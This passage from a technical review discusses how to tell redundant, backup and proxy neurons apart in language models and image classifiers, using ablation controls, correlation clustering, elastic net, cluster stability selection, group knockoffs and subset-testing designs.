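Whether two disjoint subsets can each flip the answer depends partly on how large the whole group's effect is relative to the margin. If effects added and none were negative, the group's effect would have to be more than twice the margin. In practice, a subset's effect was about 20% smaller than the sum of its neurons' separate effects, so two subsets can each succeed at a somewhat lower ratio. Less confident answers have smaller margins to overcome. Yavuz found disjoint subsets in 13 of 15 flipped chains with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off after looking at the Qwen results, so the comparison is exploratory.

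Only 22 of the 2,112 pairs across the three models interacted strongly. This is consistent with the 20% shortfall because a group of 12 contains 66 pairs. If they shared the shortfall equally, each would account for about 0.4% of the group's full effect, below the threshold for a strong interaction, which was at least 5%.

The rarity of strong interactions provides little evidence about backup neurons because of how Yavuz selected the groups. Six of the 12 neurons had the largest measured effects on their own, and the other six had the next largest effects by a gradient estimate. Neither rule would select A or B in the backup network. Yavuz acknowledges that the selection may miss neurons that matter only in combination. The claims about necessity and uniqueness apply only within the 12 neurons. Other neurons in the model could also flip the answer, so the counts of chains with alternatives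 are more likely too low than too high.

The study is also small, covering at most 11 chains per model and models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and it leaves out computation at earlier tokens. Yavuz did not check the disjoint subsets by having the model write out its answer. In the Lion King chain, four subsets of four neurons made Qwen3-1.7B write Simba, but all four contained the same two neurons.

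### Random neurons, other inputs and correlated partners

The usual control for an ablation is to ablate an equal number of random neurons from the same layers. If this does nothing, the effect of ablating the selected neurons doesn't come merely from disturbing that many neurons in those layers. The comparison is fairer when the random neurons write vectors similar in size to those of the selected neurons, since zeroing a nearly inactive neuron changes little. It also needs many random draws to show how much the effect varies between random sets, and Yavuz used only one per question.

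Gong and colleagues used a stricter version. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 that best matched the name-movers in network depth and in how much their removal hurt the task and changed the model's output. Removing these sets instead of the name-movers lowered the AUROC for finding the backups from 0.94 to about 0.40. This makes it unlikely that just any equally severe disturbance would have exposed the same heads.

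Comparing the selected neurons with random ones can't rule out that they carry a constant signal. The selected group in the capital task carried such a signal and still passed this control easily. Replacing the neurons' activations with values from similar inputs that differ in content tests for a constant signal. If the effect disappears, the neurons' differences between those inputs don't matter to the answer. A neuron chosen by a sparse probe must vary with the label to some extent, but zeroing it can still remove a large constant part along with the part that varies.

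In the two-fact task, the control of patching the selected neurons with values from a different chain lowered the margin by a median of 85% to 92%, depending on which of the three models was tested, so the neurons are sensitive to content. But this is about half the effect of patching in the matching first step, so much of the original effect may come from disrupting the answer Scar rather than supplying Simba.

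Neither control addresses redundancy. Random neurons are unlikely to include the near-copies of a selected neuron, and patching A to 0 in the backup network leaves the output at 1 regardless of where the 0 came from. Ablating unselected neurons that correlate with the selected ones does test for redundancy. For each selected neuron, the researcher finds the closest unselected partner, preferably by correlation within each class, then ablates the selected neurons alone, the partners alone, and both sets together, using the same kind of replacement each time.

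If only the selected neurons have an effect, their partners are proxies and the probe selected the right neurons. The reverse result means that the probe selected the proxies. Equal effects that add up on the margin suggest that the two groups share the signal. If neither group has an effect alone but both have a large effect together, this suggests that one can back up the other. When a partner lies in an earlier layer, ablating it may also change the selected neuron, so the researcher should repeat the test with the selected neuron held at its original value.

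Cavus and colleagues, Vankadaru and colleagues and Yavuz all compared their selected neurons with random ones, but none reports a test on neurons correlated with the selected ones. Such a test would rule out only the correlated neurons it included. When hundreds of weakly correlated neurons carry a signal together, as they may in the medical models, each neuron's most correlated partner carries only a small part of the signal the others could supply.

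## Grouping redundant neurons before testing them

A selected neuron may have many possible substitutes, so sorting neurons into groups and testing each group is more systematic than testing only the neuron's closest partner. Statisticians developed most of the grouping methods for other kinds of data, such as the activity of genes that share a biological pathway. These methods find groups that predict a label, but a researcher still has to intervene to find out which members of a group the network uses.

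### Clustering neurons by correlation

Bühlmann, Rütimann and colleagues (2012), in *Correlated variables in regression*, propose clustering correlated variables before fitting a sparse model. Applied to neurons, the more familiar of their two clustering methods works as follows:

1. Compute the correlation *r* between every pair of neurons and define their distance as 1 − |*r*|. Neurons that correlate at 0.99 or at −0.99 are then equally close.
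2. Start with each neuron as its own cluster and repeatedly merge the two closest clusters. The distance between two clusters is the average distance over all pairs with one neuron in each, a rule known as average linkage.
3. Stop just before the largest jump in the distance at which clusters merge.

The output is a partition, in which every neuron belongs to exactly one cluster.

The averaging in step 2 limits a problem called chaining. If A correlates with B at 0.8 and B correlates with C at 0.8, A and C may correlate at only 0.28. With a cut-off of 0.7, an algorithm that merged clusters whenever any one pair was close enough would group all three, and a longer chain could join neurons that are uncorrelated. Average linkage leaves C out because its average correlation with A and B is 0.54, which is below the cut-off.

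Pairwise correlations also miss some redundancy that involves three or more neurons. In an earlier example, the proxy P correlated at 0.60 with each of two unrelated causal neurons, D and E. At a cut-off of 0.5, average linkage would group P with one of them and leave out the other. Bühlmann and colleagues' other clustering method compares clusters by canonical correlation, the highest possible correlation between a weighted sum of one cluster's members and a weighted sum of the other's. Once P and D are in one cluster, their best weighted sum correlates with E at 0.75, so this method adds E.

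If two clusters together contain more neurons than there are examples, their canonical correlation will typically be 1, even if their activations are unrelated. Canonical correlation is therefore useful only when clusters contain far fewer neurons than the dataset has examples.

Size is a problem for plain correlations too. Gemma 3 4B has about 61 billion pairs of neurons. Clustering each layer separately reduces this to 52 million pairs per layer, but misses near-copies in other layers. A researcher could instead take neurons from any layer and cluster only those whose correlation with the label exceeds a threshold. Selecting neurons this way uses the labels, so any later test needs new data.

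### One representative per cluster

After clustering, Bühlmann and colleagues replace each cluster with the average of its members and fit a lasso to the averages. If a cluster's average gets a non-zero weight, all its members count as selected. In the noisy version of the two-neuron example, averaging removes most of the instability. When B's label correlation rises from 0.792 to 0.810, the weight of the average goes from 0.50 to 0.51, whereas a lasso on the separate neurons moves the entire weight from A to B.

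Averaging can also reveal signals that are too weak to detect in any single neuron. Suppose a cluster has *m* neurons, every pair of which has correlation ρ, and the cluster is uncorrelated with the others. If the neurons' true weights add up to *s*, the standardised weight of their average is *s*√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*m*). For ten neurons with true weights of 0.05 each and pairwise correlations of 0.8, this weight is 0.45.

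The method fails when the neurons in a cluster cancel out. Clustering on |*r*| groups neurons that correlate at −0.99, and their plain average is almost constant. Reversing the sign of one of them before averaging fixes this. But if the label is the difference between two positively correlated neurons, their average is uncorrelated with the label, and the lasso drops the cluster at any penalty.

The representative can also be a single neuron. *Cluster Stability Selection* (Faletto and Bien, 2022) describes the protolasso, which keeps the cluster member most correlated with the label. Its choice between near-copies is as unstable as the lasso's. This instability does little harm if the researcher reports the whole cluster, but treating the representative as the causal neuron would be a mistake.

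### Elastic net and group lasso

The elastic net needs no clusters. It takes the same activations and labels as the lasso and adds an L2 penalty, λ₂ times half the sum of squared weights, to the L1 penalty. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, introduced it partly so that strongly correlated predictors would tend to enter or leave a model together. On standardised data, their limit on the difference between two neurons' weights becomes

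|*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ| ≤ √(2(1 − ρ)) / λ₂,

where ρ is the correlation between the neurons. The numerator is the standard deviation of the difference between them, so it limits how differently they can covary with the residual. Dividing by λ₂ converts that into a limit on the weights.

Zou and Hastie's version assumed that both weights had the same sign. *On grouping effect of elastic net* (Zhou, 2013) showed that this assumption is unnecessary and that the limit is tighter when the model fits well. *Sparse Learning and Class Probability Estimation with Weighted Support Vector Machines* (2023) gives a similar limit for any loss function with a bounded slope, including the logistic loss used by most probes.

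The limit may not be very informative for typical penalties. At a correlation of 0.99 and a λ₂ of 0.1, it is 1.4, far larger than any weight in the example. The table shows that the actual difference is much smaller. All the fits use an L1 or group penalty of 0.3.

| Method | Weights of A and B when B's label correlation is 0.792 | Weights when it is 0.810 |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.50 and 0 | 0 and 0.51 |
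| Elastic net, λ₂ = 0.1 | 0.27 and 0.20 | 0.20 and 0.29 |
| Lasso on the average | 0.50 for the pair | 0.51 for the pair |
| Group lasso | 0.50 and 0 | −0.06 and 0.57 |

*Regularization approaches for support vector machines with applications to biomedical data* (2017) states that the elastic net will select all the correlated variables together, but the mathematics does not guarantee this. The elastic net in the table would give B a weight of zero if B's correlation with the label were 0.74, which is possible when A and B have a correlation of 0.99. The elastic net also outputs a list of weights, so a researcher would still have to work out which selected neurons belong together.

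Group lasso also requires the neurons to be divided into groups beforehand. It penalises each group as a whole, so a group's weights are normally either all zero or all non-zero. The version in the table, from Bühlmann and colleagues, penalises the size of the group's total contribution to the prediction. For a single group, this shrinks the unpenalised least-squares weights by a common factor, leaving them as unstable as before. At 0.792, B's weight is zero only because its exact least-squares weight is zero. The more common version penalises the size of the weights themselves and pulls the weights of near-copies together.

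Group lasso can detect neurons whose difference, such as A − B, predicts the label, which averaging misses. *Efficient Clustering of Correlated Variables and Variable Selection in High-Dimensional Linear Models* (2016) therefore recommends averaging when the true weights in a group have the same sign and group lasso when they nearly cancel. With either method, selecting a group also selects any neuron that was wrongly clustered into it.

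### Counting clusters across subsamples

Stability selection makes sparse fits less dependent on one dataset. It repeatedly draws half the examples at random, fits a lasso to each half, and keeps the variables selected in, say, 90% of the fits. This can make matters worse when variables are near-copies, because the selections are divided among the copies. If the lasso picks one of ten equally good copies each time, each copy appears in about 10% of the fits, so none is kept.

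Faletto and Bien showed this in a simulation with 200 examples and 100 variables. Ten variables were noisy copies of a strong hidden signal, each correlated with it at 0.9. Ten others were independent, weaker signals, and the rest were noise. Any one copy would have been the best single variable for prediction, yet each copy appeared in fewer fits than many of the weaker signals.

Given a partition of the neurons into clusters, their remedy is to record how often the lasso selects at least one member of each cluster. In the shared two-neuron network, with samples of 100, the lasso drops one of the two neurons about 55% of the time. Each neuron therefore appears in roughly 72% of the fits, but at least one of them appears in practically all of them. The pair passes a 90% threshold, although neither neuron would pass it alone.

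The method limits how many rarely selected clusters pass, where "rarely selected" means that the lasso would select the cluster in a half-sample with probability at most θ. If the threshold τ is above one half, the expected number of these clusters that pass is at most θ/(2τ − 1) times the expected number of them selected by a single fit on a half-sample. With θ at 0.1 and τ at 0.9, that factor is one eighth. The bound holds for any partition because it concerns how often the lasso selects a cluster, not whether the cluster matters. A cluster of 100 irrelevant neurons, each selected independently in 1% of fits, would appear in 63% of them simply because it is large.

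Grouping redundant neurons first would also make the bootstrap test of hallucination neurons more informative. Cavus and colleagues found that the sets of neurons selected for TriviaQA had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.47 across resamples. If the similarity rose to nearly 1 when calculated for clusters, the sets differed mostly because each fit selected different near-copies from the same clusters. If it stayed near 0.47, redundancy within clusters could not explain the instability, and a weak signal would be a more likely explanation.

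### Knockoffs for whole groups

*The knockoff filter for FDR control in group-sparse and multitask regression* (Dai and Barber, 2016) presents a method that, unlike those so far, estimates how many of the selected groups are false discoveries. The researcher creates a synthetic copy, or knockoff, of every group without using the labels. Each knockoff correlates with the other groups just as its original does. The researcher then fits a sparse model to the originals and knockoffs together and checks whether it selects each original over its knockoff.

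An irrelevant group should lose to its knockoff as often as it wins, so the number of clear losses estimates how many clear wins are due to luck. If 40 groups beat their knockoffs by some margin and 3 knockoffs win by the same margin, a cautious estimate of the share of false discoveries is (1 + 3)/40, or 10%. Choosing the margin to keep this estimate below a target also keeps the expected share of false discoveries among the selected groups below that target.

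*Controlled Variable Selection from Summary Statistics Only?* (2024) describes a method that tests whether a group is independent of the label given all the other variables. A false discovery is therefore a selected group that adds no information about the label beyond those variables. A true discovery does add information, but some of its members may not, and the network may not use the group at all. In the proxy network, the pair of A and B would be a correct discovery, but the guarantee would not cover the claim that B matters.

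Testing neurons in groups helps because single-neuron tests have almost no power when neurons are near-copies of each other. If neurons A and B are identical, neither adds anything once the other is known. Groups have the same problem if other groups carry the same signal. *Robust Knockoffs for Controlling False Discoveries* (2022), which studied how much investors recover when bonds default, predicted that the grouped method would do worse than its alternatives because correlations between the groups remained high. In the medical language models, where a few hundred random neurons could recover the signal, it may be that no small group adds much to the rest. Knockoffs might then select nothing even though the signal is easy to detect.

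Knockoffs are also hard to construct for so many neurons. The original construction requires more examples than variables. Later versions drop that requirement but need a model of how all the variables vary together.

### Grouping by effect on the output

Clustering neurons by activity can group neurons that have different effects. Two neurons might always be active together while one promotes "Paris" and the other suppresses it. Ablating their cluster could then leave the output unchanged because the two effects cancel. Clustering by activity can also separate neurons that have the same effect. One neuron might promote "Paris" in sentences about museums and another in sentences about politics, so their activations would hardly correlate even though their outputs match.

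One alternative is to compare what neurons write. If two neurons have activations *a*₁ and *a*₂ and output vectors *w*₁ and *w*₂, the average overlap between what they write is

average of (*a*₁*a*₂) × (*w*₁ · *w*₂).

This measure is large and positive only if the neurons tend to be active together and their output vectors point in similar directions. Using the output vectors alone would also group the two "Paris" neurons. Neither measure accounts for how later layers transform what the neurons write.

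Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, group units by their estimated effects on the final output, including those that pass through later layers. They call the method CODEC. In their main experiments it takes an image classifier, ResNet-50, and 50,000 images, and proceeds in three steps:

1. For each image, use integrated gradients to estimate how much every unit contributes to the score of the top-ranked class. The units here are channels, each of which applies one filter across the whole image.
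2. Train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild each image's list of contributions from a few recurring patterns, called modes. Each mode is a list of channels with non-negative weights.
3. Find the mode that best tracks a class of interest, then remove its most heavily weighted channels, or keep only those.

On average across layers, the modes accounted for about 85% of the variation in contributions. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two best modes for the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Across classes, choosing channels from modes of contributions gave more selective control than choosing them from modes of activations. Melander and colleagues appear to have found the modes and tested the interventions on the same collection of images, so the advantage might be smaller on new images. They also applied CODEC to models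 of the retina.

CODEC uses integrated gradients, so it can leave out proxies, but whether a backup neuron appears in any mode can depend on the baseline.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* also grouped language-model neurons by their effect, linking the six that act after the article *an*.

### Sparse-autoencoder latents as units

Another way to handle redundancy is to test latents instead of neurons. Latents are the directions that a sparse autoencoder learns from a language model's activations. If twenty neurons together carry one signal, a single latent may represent it, and the researcher can then test that latent instead of the whole group.

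But latents can be redundant too. In feature splitting, several specific latents replace one general latent, often because the autoencoder has more latents available. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, had to allow for this when they looked for latents in Gemma 3 4B that distinguish the model's default assistant from characters it plays. At the positions between turns, they kept any latent that was active in at least 40% of the samples, a deliberately permissive threshold. Even so, three latents that split a concept evenly, each active in a third of the samples, would all fail, which is the same vote-splitting problem that occurs in stability selection.

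In feature absorption, a general latent fails to activate on cases that a more specific latent covers. Suppose 20% of texts are about animals and 5% are about dogs. If a "dog" latent absorbs the dog texts, the "animal" latent is active only on the remaining 15%. The two are never active together, so their correlation is about −0.10, and clustering by correlation would not group them. Ablating the "animal" latent would then have no effect on texts about dogs, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model has no general representation of animals.

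Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, list splitting and absorption among their reasons for returning to neurons. Latents also reproduce the original activations only approximately. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers looked for neurons that make a verb agree with its subject, using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four tasks and testing on 40 more. They measured two things:

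- faithfulness, which is how much of the preference for the correct verb remains when they set every neuron outside the chosen set to its average activation;
- completeness, which is how much of the preference remains when they do this to the chosen set instead.

About 200 neurons came close to the ideal values of 1 and 0. With a better attribution method, sets of neurons were about as small as sets of latents of the same quality.

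Completeness is a useful test for backup neurons. If neurons outside the chosen set could sustain the behaviour on their own, the preference would remain without the set. A completeness value near 0 is therefore evidence that, on average for this task, no separate set of feed-forward neurons can do this. It doesn't show that all 200 neurons in the chosen set matter, because some could be proxies.

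### From groups to roles

The procedure below uses the candidate groups from these methods to determine each neuron's role. It combines existing techniques, but no study of hallucination neurons has yet carried it out in full. Cavus and colleagues suggest part of it for future work, a control that intervenes on neurons highly correlated with the selected ones.

1. **Split the data.** Divide it by question, so that answers to the same question never end up on both sides. Use one part to form groups and the other to test them.
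2. **Form the groups.** Cluster neurons by absolute correlation, preferably calculated within each class, and record which neurons have opposite signs. Use cluster stability selection to choose the groups worth testing. Add neurons with similar estimated effects on the output, even if their activations do not correlate.
3. **Test each group jointly.** Ablate or patch all the members at once and measure the effect on the margin between two answers. Do the same with random groups from the same layers, matched in size and in how much the intervention changes what the group writes.
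4. **Test the members.** Intervene on each neuron alone and in combination with others. Do this even when the joint test shows no effect, because members with opposite effects can cancel.
5. **Assign roles.** Compare the effect of removing a neuron first with the effect of removing it after other members.

Hod and colleagues ablated each of their groups of neurons in image classifiers and compared the damage with that from ablating 19 random groups of the same size. Their groups were unusually important more often than chance would predict, but not always more important on average. In step 3, matching only the number of neurons would be too lenient for neurons that write in similar directions. If nine neurons each write a vector of length 1 in the same direction, their sum has length 9, while nine such vectors in random directions typically add up to a length of about 3. The researcher should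 therefore match the length of the group's combined change, not the average length of its members' output vectors.

The number of random control groups also limits the strength of the evidence. With 19 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 20, which a group reaches by beating all of them. A researcher testing twenty groups would expect about one such result by chance, and would need several hundred controls per group to correct for the number of tests.

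For step 5, the following patterns distinguish the main roles.

| Role within the group | Effect when removed alone | Effect when removed after other members |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | None | None, whichever members are already gone |
| Backup | None or little | Large once the other backups are gone |
| Shares the signal | Some | About the same |
| Needed together with another | Large | None once the other is gone |

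In practice, "none" has to mean an effect too small to matter, and the researcher should set the limit for this before the test. Suppose that removing the whole group changes the margin by 2 and the limit is 5% of that change, or 0.1. If a single neuron's effect varies between inputs with a standard deviation of 1, about 385 inputs are needed for a 95% confidence interval of ±0.1 around its average. A non-significant result on 50 inputs would not be enough to call a neuron a proxy.

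### Two backups and a proxy

Suppose three neurons, A, B and C, are all 1 when some feature is present and 0 otherwise, and the network outputs min(1, A + C). A and C are backups for each other, and B is a proxy. A sparse probe might select only B, even though ablating B doesn't change the output.

With the feature present, ablating each possible set gives these results:

| Ablated neurons | Output | Loss |
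|---|---|---|
| A, B or C alone | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 |
| B and C | 1 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 1 |

Ablating any single neuron has no effect. The output falls only when A and C are both ablated. Removing B never changes the output, whichever neurons are already gone, so B is a proxy. Removing either A or C lowers the output once the other is gone, so they are backups.

The Shapley values are one half for A, zero for B and one half for C. If the researcher removes the neurons one at a time in a random order, the output falls when the second of A and C is removed. Each is the second of the two to be removed in half of all orders, and removing B never changes the output. As in the two-neuron example, the Shapley values identify the proxy but, unlike the table of subsets, can't distinguish backups from neurons that share the signal.

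### The cost of testing subsets

Three neurons have only seven non-empty subsets, but twenty have 1,048,575, and testing each subset on 385 inputs would take about 400 million runs of the model.

A design with fewer interventions removes each neuron alone, then all but one in turn, then the whole group. For twenty neurons this takes 41 interventions, and it is enough for the example above, because keeping only A or only C preserves the output and keeping only B does not. It can fail if the behaviour needs several neurons at once. Suppose B is a proxy and the output is 1 when at least two of A, C and D are on. Removing any one neuron then has no effect, and keeping only one always gives 0, so B gives the same results as the others. Removing pairs distinguishes B, because removing A and C stops the behaviour but removing A and B does not.

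Another option is to start with the whole group ablated and restore its neurons one at a time. Each neuron stays restored if the behaviour is still absent, and is ablated again if the behaviour returns. In the example with two backups and a proxy, this leaves A and C ablated, whatever order the neurons are restored in. A group of twenty takes 21 interventions.

If removing more neurons never helps the behaviour, the search ends with a set of ablated neurons in which restoring any one brings the behaviour back. There may be other such sets, and the order of restoration can determine which one the search finds. If the rule were output = min(A, C), for example, the search would end with only the neuron it tried to restore second still ablated. A neuron outside the final set is therefore not necessarily a proxy, and the search is worth repeating in several orders.

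### Cut-offs, datasets and unrealistic states

The clustering cut-off affects all the later steps. A strict cut-off, such as 0.95, gives small groups that take little compute to test but may put two backups in different groups. Testing each group alone would then show no effect, because the other backup would still be active. A loose cut-off, such as 0.5, is more likely to keep backups together but brings in many neurons with other functions, and ablating those could damage the model for unrelated reasons. No single value is right for every network, so a researcher should repeat the analysis at several cut-offs. If the role assigned to a neuron changes with the cut-off, the evidence for that role is weak.

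Groups can also change with the dataset. For example, neurons that correlate only because they all respond to answer length would no longer form a group on answers of equal length. Grouping neurons separately on two datasets and keeping only the pairs that appear in both would remove such cases. It could also clarify how much the hallucination neurons selected on different datasets overlap. Cavus and colleagues found that the sets selected on BioASQ and NQ-Open in Gemma shared no neurons, but some neurons in one set might be near-copies of neurons in the other.

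Ablating a group of neurons together can put the network in a state it never normally reaches, and the risk grows with the size of the group. Replacing all the group's activations with their values on one other input, rather than with zeros or values from several inputs, partly solves this. The activations then remain consistent with one another, although they may not be consistent with those in the rest of the network.

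This works for the joint test but not for assigning roles to individual neurons, which requires changing one near-copy without the other. The joint test can therefore give fairly realistic evidence that the network uses a group. Evidence about individual members comes from unusual states, and the more similar two neurons are, the more unusual those states have to be.
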